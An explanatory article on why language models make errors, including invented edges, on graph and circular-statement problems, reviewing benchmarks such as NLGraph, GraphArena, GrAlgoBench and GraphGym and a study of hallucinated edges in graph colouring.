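# Why Language Models Hallucinate on Graph and Circular-Logic Problems

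## Graphs, circular statements and next-token prediction

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one small piece, or token, after another. They do this well enough to write essays, translate and program, but researchers have recorded recurring errors on problems in which every part constrains the others and no part comes first. Examples include finding the shortest route through a network, detecting a loop in it, and deciding who tells the truth when several people make claims about each other. Some of the wrong answers rely on a connection that the problem never contained. According to one popular explanation, a program that only predicts what comes next cannot keep track of a structure that has to stay the same throughout its answer.

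### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. The model takes all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In this loop, called autoregressive generation, the model's earlier output becomes part of its next input, and no token is removed once it has been added.

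If p is the prompt and r₁, r₂, … rₙ are the tokens of the answer, the model's probability for the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

P(r₁ … rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁ … rₙ₋₁)

Training begins with the same kind of guess, in a stage called pretraining, where the model works through billions of tokens of text and predicts each one in turn. After every guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the correct token more likely, then continues from the correct text, whatever the model guessed. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. Always supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. Next-token prediction therefore covers two procedures, because the model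 predicts from the true text during training and from its own text during use. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of language models often conflate the two.

Three more training stages usually follow. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of requests and good responses. Preference alignment trains the model to produce responses that people, or other models, rank higher. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes whole answers to problems with checkable solutions and receives a reward for the correct ones. A reasoning model has learned, usually through this last stage, to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. These steps are ordinary tokens that become part of the text, so the model can use them when it predicts later tokens.

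Nearly all these systems are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into the current one, and a small network then transforms each position's numbers separately. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's output, so easy and hard tokens go through the same number of layers.

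### One small graph

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a directed graph each edge has a direction, like a one-way street. A prompt usually presents a graph as a list of edges, and a directed graph with five nodes might look like this:

A→B, B→C, C→A, C→D, A→E, E→D

A path is a run of edges in which each edge starts where the one before it ended. Two paths lead from A to D without repeating a node. A→B→C→D has three edges and A→E→D has two, so A→E→D is the shortest path. If edges have weights, such as distances, the shortest path is the one with the smallest total weight. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node, such as A→B→C→A. Connectivity is whether any path joins two nodes. Paths lead from A to every other node, but none lead from D, because no edge leaves it. Without the arrows, a path would join every pair of nodes. *Can Language Models Solve Graph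 Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests models on connectivity and cycle detection with true-or-false questions about undirected graphs, whose edges have no arrows.

Graph colouring also ignores direction. The solver gives each node one of a limited number of colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The example needs three colours because A, B and C are all joined to one another; D can reuse A's colour and E can reuse B's. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, also posed the puzzle without mentioning graphs, as a group of people choosing shirts, none of whom wants to match a friend.

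Such problems suit researchers because an ordinary program can compute the exact answer, the number of nodes and edges sets the difficulty, and the prompt contains everything the solver needs. They are awkward for a language model, which reads and writes text in sequence. The order of the edge list carries no information, so the six edges above can be listed in 720 different orders that all describe the same graph. But the answer has to be written in order, and the right first step depends on the later ones. A model writing the shortest path from A to D must choose B or E after A. Both nodes are connected to A and both lead to D, so the model has to follow each branch as far as D to find out which is shorter.

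Lookahead is working out a later part of an answer in order to choose an earlier part. Once the answer reads A→E, the rest is easy, because only one edge leaves E. Nearly all the difficulty of this problem is therefore in one factor of the product above, the probability of E given the prompt and A. A chain of thought can shift that difficulty. The model can write out both routes, count their edges and then copy the shorter one, so the information it needs to choose E is already in the text when it starts the answer.

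### Statements that refer to each other

A set of statements is circular when the truth of at least one depends on itself, directly or through the others. The smallest case is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives a version with two siblings. Max claims that what Agnes says is true, and Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. If Max is right, Agnes is right, so Max is wrong. If Max is wrong, Agnes is wrong, so Max is right.

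Drawing an arrow from each statement to the one it is about produces a graph, which here is a cycle of two nodes. Most circular sets of statements don't produce a contradiction as this one does. If Agnes says instead that Max's claim is true, the two claims can both be true or both be false. With ordinary statements, a solver can use propagation, which means starting from a known truth value and working out the others one by one. In a circle, no truth value is known at the start, so the solver has to assume one, follow it all the way around, and check whether it comes back unchanged.

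### What counts as a hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Its opening example is a false claim about the world. Asked for Kalai's birthday, a leading open model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such an error extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, and it can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998. The date is correct, but the answer is still a hallucination because the task was to use the information in the prompt. *HalluLens* (2025) likewise criticises earlier surveys for equating hallucination with factual error.

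For graphs and circular statements, the useful sense of hallucination is the intrinsic one, a claim that contradicts information in the prompt. An edge list is normally complete, so asserting an unlisted edge contradicts it just as much as denying a listed one. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the context links John to Kim and Kim to Scott, and the model then asserts a direct link from John to Scott.

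An error in carrying out a method is different from a hallucination. If a model answers the question about A and D with A→B→D, it has hallucinated the edge B→D, which is not in the list. If it answers A→B→C→D, every edge is real, but the model has failed to find, or failed to prefer, the shorter route. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses a broader definition that also counts logical inconsistency within a response as hallucination. The narrower definition is useful in practice because misreading a problem and executing a search badly may well have different causes and remedies.

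It is not always clear whether an error is a hallucination or another kind of mistake. Kalai and colleagues count it as an intrinsic hallucination when DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answers 2 or 3, but it could equally be called a counting error. Errors about an edge list are usually easier to classify, because a reader can check whether the edge is in the list.

### The thesis and four candidate causes

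The popular explanation is that a sequence predictor cannot hold a fixed logical structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that a next-token predictor is merely "an impressive improv artist". Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It attributes language models' failures at sudoku to "an inherent structural limitation on autoregressive language models", which neither more computing power nor more practice puzzles would remove. The company has a competing model to sell, which scores complete candidate answers and revises them. A few weeks earlier, its *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) had listed three problems: models write token by token, training scores them locally instead of on the whole chain of reasoning, and discrete tokens are hard to adjust in small ways.

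Taken literally, "cannot" is too strong. The product formula given earlier is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. A next-token predictor with enough computing power can therefore reproduce any pattern of answers, including correct shortest paths. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. Their analysis of why models err does not depend on next-word prediction, and they remark that, statistically, predicting one word at a time matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They add that this ignores computation, which matters a great deal in path-finding. The chain rule guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, but not that a network of realistic size can compute it or that training will find it.

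The thesis must be more specific before evidence can test it. The hallucinations could come from generation, the training objective, the number of layers or the training data.

If the fault lies in generation, the model has learned the task but makes errors while writing the answer. On the example graph, it might by chance sample B after A. The generation loop keeps B, and the edges then allow only C, followed by D or A, so the best answer still available is one edge too long. Small chances of error also add up over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that an external checker could repair this kind of failure by detecting the bad step and sending the model back to try another.

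Such a checker does not help if the model never learned to favour E over B. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the training objective can prevent it from learning this. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct beginning A→E and only has to find the edge that leaves E, so it can fit the later tokens of a path without planning one. Those tokens therefore do little to teach the choice between E and B, which needs lookahead. In that case, the remedy would be to train the same network with a different objective. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can express the solution to a path-finding task, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) starts from the open question of whether teacher forcing can teach it that solution.

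The number of layers limits how much computation a model can do before it produces the next token. Following A→E→D takes two hops, but a path of forty edges may take far more successive steps, and the number of layers stays the same. If a model has too few layers, it should do well on short paths and badly on long ones. It should also improve when it can write out intermediate steps, since each new token brings another pass through the layers.

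The remaining possible cause is the training data. A model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training examples without doing the computation that the task requires. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models they tested judged connectivity partly by how often the prompt mentioned a node. In the example list, A and C appear three times and the other nodes twice, but these counts don't show whether any particular pair is connected. Models can also wrongly use memorised material. Dai and colleagues trained transformers on routes through parts of one fixed graph, and early in training the models often used edges that belonged to the full graph but not to the part in the prompt. More training examples, or more varied ones, would be the remedy for errors caused by the data.

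These causes can act together, and separating them requires control over the model. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small transformers that researchers train from scratch on data they generate themselves. Commercial models allow little such control because their developers often keep the weights and training procedure secret, as Heyman and Zylberberg note, and some also hide the chain of thought. Commercial reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards finished answers rather than single tokens, so a failure that teacher forcing produces in a small network may not persist in a large one.

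## How accurately models solve graph problems, by hand and with code

Since 2023, several research groups have tested commercial models on graph problems with known answers, using larger graphs and stronger models over time. In nearly all of these tests, accuracy falls as the graph grows. In the recent ones, much of the loss disappears when the model writes and runs a program instead of solving the problem by hand (in text alone).

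### First tests, on graphs of up to 50 nodes

The NLGraph benchmark, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023, covers eight tasks on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. Most of its scores come from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation that predates reasoning models. On connectivity, where random guessing scores 50%, the model scored 71% with a plain question and 87% with the best prompting method. On shortest-path problems, picking a valid route at random would find the shortest one about 6% of the time. With worked examples that included a chain of thought, the model found the shortest route in 64% of problems with 5 to 10 nodes and 30% of problems with 11 to 20.

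The model did worse at detecting cycles. Asked directly, it scored exactly 50% at each of three difficulty levels. Half the graphs contain a cycle, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%. Worked examples raised the average to 70%, but on graphs of 26 to 35 nodes the chain-of-thought version reached only 53%.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "Let's construct a graph with the nodes and edges first" to the prompt. This raised accuracy on cycle detection from 67% to 72% but did not improve it on Hamilton paths, which are routes that visit every node exactly once, where it went from 24% to 22%. On Hamilton path and matching problems, the model did 1 to 10 percentage points better with no worked examples than with several.

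Two sets of 120 unusual graphs tested the suspicion that the model judged connectivity by how often the prompt mentioned a node. The first set asks about the two ends of a long chain, which are connected but each appear in only one edge. With chain-of-thought examples, accuracy fell from 85% on ordinary graphs to 41%, which is worse than guessing. The second set asks about two nodes from separate dense clusters, which both appear often but have no path between them. With the same prompting method, accuracy barely fell on this set.

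If models relied on counting mentions, they should fail on both sets. The results also depend on the prompt, since the chain score rose to 92.5% when the researchers dropped the examples and just asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct answer is yes for every chain question and no for every cluster question, so a bias towards one answer would also affect these scores.

A model can guess the right answer to a question when the answer is yes or no, or a small number. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the model to name the nodes or the path behind each answer, and a script checks them against the graph. The script sorts answers into four groups: correct, suboptimal (allowed by the graph but not the best), hallucinatory (in the right format but not allowed by the graph) and missing. In one problem, models had to find the largest group of researchers who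 had all written papers with one another. DeepSeek-V2 named the right four people. GPT-4o named a valid group of three, which is suboptimal. Llama 3 8B named four people who had not all written papers with one another, which is hallucinatory, but a test that checked only the size of the group would have marked its answer correct.

Ten models worked on 10,000 problems drawn from real networks, such as flight routes and co-authorships. Four of the ten tasks have fast exact algorithms. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, answered 82% correctly on small graphs and 59% on large ones, which had at most 50 nodes. Its share of hallucinatory answers was 13% on small graphs and 30% on large ones. Smaller models did far worse, and Llama 3 8B gave hallucinatory answers to 78% of the large problems. The other six tasks are NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a fast exact algorithm for them.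 On large graphs, no model answered more than 8% of these correctly.

GraphArena's "hallucinatory" label covers more than invented edges. One task is to find a graph's diameter, the longest of all the shortest paths between its nodes. An answer must at least be a shortest path between two nodes, so a route that uses only real edges but takes a detour also counts as hallucinatory. GPT-4o's rate of hallucinatory answers on this task rose from 16% on graphs of 5 nodes to more than 80% on graphs of 30, but an unknown part of that rise comes from bad searches rather than misread graphs.

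Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini up to 16 attempts at a problem and had a checker pick the best. This removed many of the hallucinatory answers, but accuracy improved mainly on the easiest of the three tasks. The errors that remained after 16 attempts were probably not just due to chance in sampling. Extra training produced larger gains in small models. After training on 10,000 more problems with correct solutions, Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the fast-algorithm tasks rose from 20% to 84% on small graphs and from 10% to 42% on large ones.

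### Reasoning models on larger graphs

Neither benchmark tested reasoning models. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, February 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench to test them. Its 2,700 graphs are taken from real networks of streets, flights, co-authors, Wikipedia links and database entries, in six size bands from 8–15 nodes to 121–160. Graphs in the largest band average about 400 edges.

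The nine tasks fall into three families, according to the kind of method that models tend to use:

- Enumeration means going through all the candidates. The tasks are to find the highest number of edges at any node, the heaviest triangle and the largest group of mutually connected nodes.
- Exploration means searching outwards from a starting point. The tasks are to count the paths in a tree whose weights exceed a limit, to count the nodes within a given number of steps, and to find the diameter.
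- Intuition, the benchmark's name for greedy methods, means building a solution from the best-looking next step. One task is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that links all the nodes. The others are to find the largest subgraph in which every node keeps at least k edges, and the node that can reach the fewest others within a distance limit.

Each model tried every problem eight times, except the more expensive models, which tried each four times. Zhang and colleagues report two scores. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and cons@k counts it only if the most common answer is right. Pass@k is generous, because a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem on any given attempt would score about 66% over eight independent attempts.

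Even so, scores drop steeply as the graphs get larger. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved nearly every problem with 8 to 15 nodes by the generous measure, but only 87% at 31–50 nodes, 59% at 81–120 and 47% at 121–160. Most models stayed below 50% in the largest size range. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% there on pass@k and 36% on cons@k. Its pass@k score is an average of 86% on enumeration tasks, 54% on exploration tasks and 10% on intuition tasks.

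Long reasoning lets Qwen3-32B handle larger graphs before it fails, but there is no sign in the GrAlgoBench results that it removes the limit. At 16 to 30 nodes, the model's most common answer was right 85% of the time with its long chain of thought switched on and 43% with it off. At 31 to 50 nodes, accuracy with reasoning on dropped to 63%.

Larger graphs are harder because both the search and the text get longer. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened only the node names, which increased the average prompt from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On the triangle task, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 22%, and that of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 68% to 10%. The graphs and the correct procedure had not changed, so search depth alone cannot fully explain these errors.

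The output limit may explain part of the drop. A list of 200 edges contains 400 node names, and the prompt also lists the 80 nodes, so each name in a 64,000-token prompt takes up roughly 130 tokens. Writing out the edges once in full would take more than 50,000 tokens, but the study capped each answer at 32,768. A model could abbreviate the names, but it would then have to keep track of the abbreviations.

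Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same kind of problem as an edge list, a list of neighbours, a table and a set of numbered nodes, and concluded that the format of the graph matters less than its length. Most of the scores are close across formats, but on minimum spanning tree problems with 31 to 50 nodes, the model scored 23% with the edge list or the neighbour list and 53% with the table or the numbered nodes.

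### What went wrong in the wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues had a language model divide each response with a wrong final answer into sections, then had OpenAI's o3-mini label the errors in every section. Three postgraduate students reviewed a sample and agreed with the labels. For Qwen3-32B, choosing the wrong algorithm accounted for less than 6% of the errors on the exploration and intuition tasks, while mistakes in carrying out the algorithm accounted for 35% on exploration and 49% on intuition. In those mistakes, the model typically updated an intermediate result wrongly or skipped a node or an edge.

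In both families, more than 21% of the errors were what the study calls graph memorization errors, in which the model added nodes or edges that were not in the graph or left out ones that were. The share reached 42.6% in the version of the model without long reasoning. GrAlgoBench does not include graph colouring or puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, so these proportions may not hold for them.

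Redundancy, meaning needless repetition, accounts for another 38% of the labels on exploration tasks. The study defines redundancy as something that does not make an answer wrong, so it is odd to count it among the causes of wrong answers. Without it, about a third of the remaining labels are misremembered graphs and more than half are execution errors. Both are common enough to matter, and fixing one won't necessarily fix the other.

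Reasoning models often stop to check their own work. To measure how often these checks find mistakes, the study split responses at words such as "wait" and "but", which tend to mark a change of direction, and had another language model classify the pieces. Checking took up a substantial part of the text, but in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found an error, and many only restated earlier steps.

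A check counted as effective only if it correctly identified an earlier mistake, so a sensible check of a correct step counted as ineffective. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how often models notice their own mistakes, which would require also counting the mistakes they missed. It does show that the amount of checking in a response is a poor guide to whether the result is right.

### Writing a program instead

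A model that can run code can write a program to do the search. The first results were mixed. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write and run programs for the GraphArena tasks that have fast algorithms, its accuracy on large graphs rose from 44% to 51%, and the share of hallucinatory answers fell from 37% to 23%. On small graphs, its accuracy dropped from 77% to 63%. They attributed the drop to errors in copying the graph from the text and in writing the code.

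The gain from using code is far larger for 2025 models. Zhang and colleagues compared three of them on three GrAlgoBench tasks. The table gives pass@k scores for graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, by hand and then with code.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 76.0% → 96.0% | 90.0% → 94.0% | 56.7% → 99.0% |
| Nodes within k steps | 40.0% → 98.0% | 43.3% → 100% | 60.0% → 100% |
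| Minimum spanning tree | 0% → 97.3% | 16.6% → 98.7% | 3.3% → 100% |

At 121 to 160 nodes all three models scored zero on the spanning tree by hand, and between 88% and 100% with code.

GPT-5-mini's rise from 3.3% by hand to 100% with code narrows down the cause of its failures by hand. To write the program, the model had to copy a few hundred weighted edges from the prompt. Frequent copying errors would have produced wrong totals, though a few could have gone unnoticed because errors in heavy edges that the tree does not use have no effect on the total. The model could therefore read a graph of this size and choose the right algorithm. By hand, it failed to carry out hundreds of small steps, each of which depends on the state left by the one before.

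The experiment is also some evidence against the claim that next-token prediction cannot handle such problems, because the model wrote the program by predicting tokens, as it writes anything else. Running the program then stores intermediate results exactly and carries out every step. The experiment doesn't test whether the network can do the search itself, so Zhang and colleagues keep the code condition out of their main scores. Minimum spanning trees are also standard textbook material, and a model can call a ready-made function to find them.

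*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026 by a different group (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues), introduced the GraphGym benchmark, which tests both reservations. Of its 202 tasks, 73% combine two to four simpler ones, and the graphs have 10 to 10,000 nodes. The models answered in text, wrote a program with the graph given in the prompt, or wrote a program that loads the graph from a file. The scores are the average percentages of fully correct answers.

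| Condition | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in text | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Program, graph in the prompt | 77.9 | 52.3 | 23.1 | 14.2 |
| Program, graph in a file | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 46.3 |

Code helps much less when the model has to read the graph from its prompt. With the graph in a file, scores hardly change up to 1,000 nodes, and they fall at 10,000 mainly because programs run out of time or memory. With the graph in the prompt, scores collapse almost as fast as they do in text. The second row overstates the models' accuracy, because the test ran each program on a clean copy of the graph. When the program also had to extract the graph from the prompt, the average score across models fell from 39.0% to 24.5%. The models extracted the graph correctly only 54.5% of the time.

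At the largest size, some of the loss in accuracy comes from the length of the input. A sparse graph with 10,000 nodes takes about 117,000 tokens, close to the limit of what many models can read at once, and a dense one would take millions.

GraphGym also shows how much ready-made functions help. Strong models writing code scored 97.8% on textbook tasks with only 10 nodes, but between 72.5% and 85.0% on tasks adapted from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Ready-made functions rarely solve those exercises outright. Combining tasks lowered scores in every condition, with a drop of 14 to 21 percentage points from one task to four.

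Differences in graph size and in the models tested may explain why GraphGym found copying failures while GrAlgoBench found near-perfect spanning trees. GrAlgoBench's code experiment stopped at 160 nodes. GraphGym went to 10,000 and mostly used open models of moderate size, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the strongest commercial model. Together, the results suggest that a model can copy a graph reliably up to some size that depends on the model, and that beyond that size its copying errors end up in the program.

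### The strongest models of 2026

None of these studies tested the best models of late 2026. GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, is the closest thing to a running record. The prompt contains a long list of edges, and the model has to do a breadth-first search from a given node. It finds the nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on to a given depth, and returns the nodes at that depth.

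Models score high on shorter prompts. On LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*, an online leaderboard for prompts under 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranks first with 94.0%, and the 11 listed models average 66.2%. Scores differ more between models on longer prompts. On LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, Claude Mythos Preview ranks first with 80.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. LLM Stats compiled these figures, so they are weaker evidence than a developer's own report or an independent test.

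Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released with the models in June, has a section on the GraphWalks test. An unofficial wiki, jc-aiwiki, lists scores of 79.4% for these models with million-token contexts and 68.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures are right, the strongest models now get most of a breadth-first search right on prompts far longer than those on which DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 22%. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

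There is less evidence after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, measures long-context ability only with ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also lists only ProgramBench under that heading. Anthropic says it values the test because it resembles practical use. Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session and 93% after five. These scores are impressive, but they don't measure how often the model would lose track of an edge in a graph.

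In the Opus 5 card's one relevant test by hand, the model solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and human experts gave its proofs full marks. It could write up to 256,000 tokens per answer, nearly eight times the cap in GrAlgoBench. Scores from the earlier benchmarks may understate what a current model can do by hand with that many tokens, although nobody has shown this for large graphs.

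AI systems have also made discoveries about graphs. A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions, and its corners and edges form a graph. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path always joins any two corners, its length bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. This matters in optimization because the simplex method, a standard algorithm, searches for the best solution by moving from corner to corner.

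On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by AI, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) counts the conjecture among the two big open problems in optimization. The mathematician Gil Kalai announced the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

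When an AI system settles a question about path lengths in a whole class of graphs, that is good evidence that such systems can reason about connected structures to some extent, but it is much weaker evidence about the error rates in this section. A proof has to succeed only once, and a checker like Lean can reject any number of failed attempts. Finding the minimum spanning tree of a 140-node graph by hand requires no new idea, but the model must make hundreds of small updates in a row without a mistake, and usually nothing checks them before it answers.

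## Invented edges and misread graphs

A model can reason soundly and still get a graph problem wrong if it misreads the graph in the prompt. Suppose it must colour four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, using three colours, so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Every pair of nodes has an edge except 2 and 3. Nodes 0, 1 and 2 are all joined to one another, so they need three different colours, say red, green and blue. Node 3 is joined to 0 and 1 but not to 2, so it can also be blue. If the model writes in its chain of thought that an edge joins 2 and 3, no colour is left for node 3, and the model declares the problem impossible, which is true only of the graph it has described. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists coherent deductions from a distorted graph as one way a reasoning model can reach a wrong answer.

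An extra edge adds a restriction, so it can make a solvable problem look impossible but never the reverse. Forgetting an edge has the opposite effect, because the model may accept a colouring that breaks a real restriction. The type of wrong answer is therefore a clue to whether the model added or forgot an edge.

### Colouring graphs with eight nodes

Heyman and Zylberberg investigated this clue in six reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, and Grok 3 Mini Beta at low and high.

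Their main test uses 500 random graphs with 8 nodes, 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23 (the maximum possible is 28). The model has to say whether four colours are enough and, if so, give a colouring. Four colours are enough for 306 of the graphs. Each problem comes in two wordings. One is mathematical, with numbered vertices and a set of edges such as (0,3) and (0,5). The other is the puzzle about friends and shirts, in which the nodes are eight people from Alice to Heather. Every model answered every problem five times in each wording, so each model gave 1,530 answers to solvable problems per wording.

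Error rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable problems wrong in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical wording, while in the friends wording o3-mini made two and Grok 3 Mini made five. Most models made more errors in the friends wording, though Grok 3 Mini at low effort made fewer. On a simpler set, with four nodes and two colours, no model made more than 5 errors in 315 answers, so the four-node example above illustrates the mechanism at a size where models rarely fail.

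A model can answer wrongly by giving a colouring for a graph that has no valid one, giving a faulty colouring for a graph that has a valid one, or calling a solvable problem "impossible". For every model except Grok 3 Mini at high effort, false "impossible" answers made up most of the errors, and they were also the most frequent error as a share of the problems on which each kind could occur. Grok 3 Mini at high effort gave two false "impossible" answers and three faulty colourings.

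Invented edges would produce this pattern, but so would poor searching. A model can check a colouring it has found against the list of edges, but if it searches badly and finds none, it may conclude that none exists. The final answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Counting the invented edges

Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs that searched the responses for claims that a particular edge exists, and reviewed the apparent false claims by hand. The programs miss some claims, so the counts are approximate lower bounds. Chains of thought were visible for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini but hidden for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, so for Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort the search covered only the explanations that came with false "impossible" answers. The other models explained too little to check. The researchers did not count forgotten edges,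 because omissions are much harder to spot than false claims.

All three models with visible chains of thought invented edges in some responses. The researchers checked whether each false "impossible" answer would have been correct if the invented edges had been real. This was true of 33 of 39 answers from DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematical wording and 15 of 16 from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the friends wording, but only 17 of 143 from Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical wording.

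These shares (85%, 94% and 12%) make the models look more different than they are. Invented edges account for 33 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, 15 from Gemini and 17 from Grok 3 Mini, or about 1% to 2% of each model's 1,530 answers to solvable problems. Grok 3 Mini at low effort stands out because it also gave more than 120 false "impossible" answers that invented edges don't explain. Invented edges cause errors in all three models, but they are the main cause only in DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini.

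The Gemini figure needs particular caution. A model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so Gemini could have invented the edge to justify "impossible" instead of being misled by it. Gemini and Grok 3 Mini also sometimes gave word-for-word identical responses to repeats of the same question, so the 16 answers may include fewer than 16 separate mistakes.

Many responses contained an invented edge and still reached the correct answer, because the graph was impossible to colour anyway, because it remained colourable with the extra edge, or because the model noticed its mistake. Heyman and Zylberberg saw a considerable number of these corrections but did not count them.

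### Which edges the models invent

Models invented some missing edges more often than others. In the mathematical wording, they generally invented (6,7) most often, followed by (5,6) and, less often, (5,7). In the friends wording, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names alphabetically, followed by one between Fran and George. Random slips would have produced every missing edge about equally often, because the random graphs treated all nodes alike and no pair was much more likely than another to lack an edge.

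Heyman and Zylberberg also gave o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, 500 larger graphs with 12 nodes and six colours. The most common false edge was now (10,11), or Kathy and Larry. So the models are biased towards linking the last nodes in the graph, not 6 and 7 specifically.

"Last" could mean that the nodes have the highest numbers or that their edge comes at the end of the list. In the example prompts that the researchers print, the edges appear in numerical order, so (6,7), when it exists, is the final item. The experiments did not shuffle the list, so they cannot show whether the models confuse high numbers with one another, as Heyman and Zylberberg suspect, or predict that the list ends with that pair.

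### Testing whether the edges cause the errors

A chain of thought is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also tested the effect of invented edges using only the final answers. They built two new sets of solvable problems with 8 nodes and four colours, each with 100 graphs for every edge count from 20 to 23. In the first set, every graph has at least one missing edge that would make it impossible to colour if added. In the second, adversarial set, every graph lacks the edge (6,7) and becomes impossible to colour if that edge is added.

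The graphs in the adversarial set are like the four-node example, but larger. If adding (6,7) makes a graph impossible to colour, then nodes 6 and 7 must have the same colour in every valid colouring, since any colouring that gave them different colours would still be valid with the extra edge. A model that invents (6,7) will therefore rule out every solution.

If invented edges cause false "impossible" answers, models should do worse on the first new set than on the original problems, and worse again on the adversarial set. Almost all models did so in both wordings, although the pattern was less clear for models that made few errors. The rise in errors from the first new set to the adversarial set is stronger evidence, because the two sets have the same numbers of edges. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, invented edges explained few of the false "impossible" answers on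 the original problems but far more on the adversarial set.

A model would also fail on these graphs if it tended to give the last two nodes different colours without inventing an edge between them. This explanation is less likely because many of the wrong answers explicitly include the false edge. A tighter control would have renumbered the adversarial graphs so that the decisive pair was (0,1) instead of (6,7), changing only the labels.

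### Was weak search to blame?

In an earlier study, the same two researchers attributed the errors of o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to weak search. They gave each solvable graph a "greedy score", which estimates how easily a solver can colour it one node at a time without going back to change a colour. Both models made many more errors on graphs with low scores, where a solver has to explore alternatives. But low-scoring graphs also tend to have many edges, and models make more errors on graphs with many edges, so weak search may not be the cause.

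Heyman and Zylberberg therefore repeated the comparison on 711 solvable graphs that all had either 19 or 20 edges. Each model tried each graph five times, in the mathematical wording. With the number of edges nearly constant, the relationship reversed, and both models made fewer errors on the graphs that should have been harder to search. They cannot explain the reversal, but it is strong evidence that the original correlation did not show a weakness in searching.

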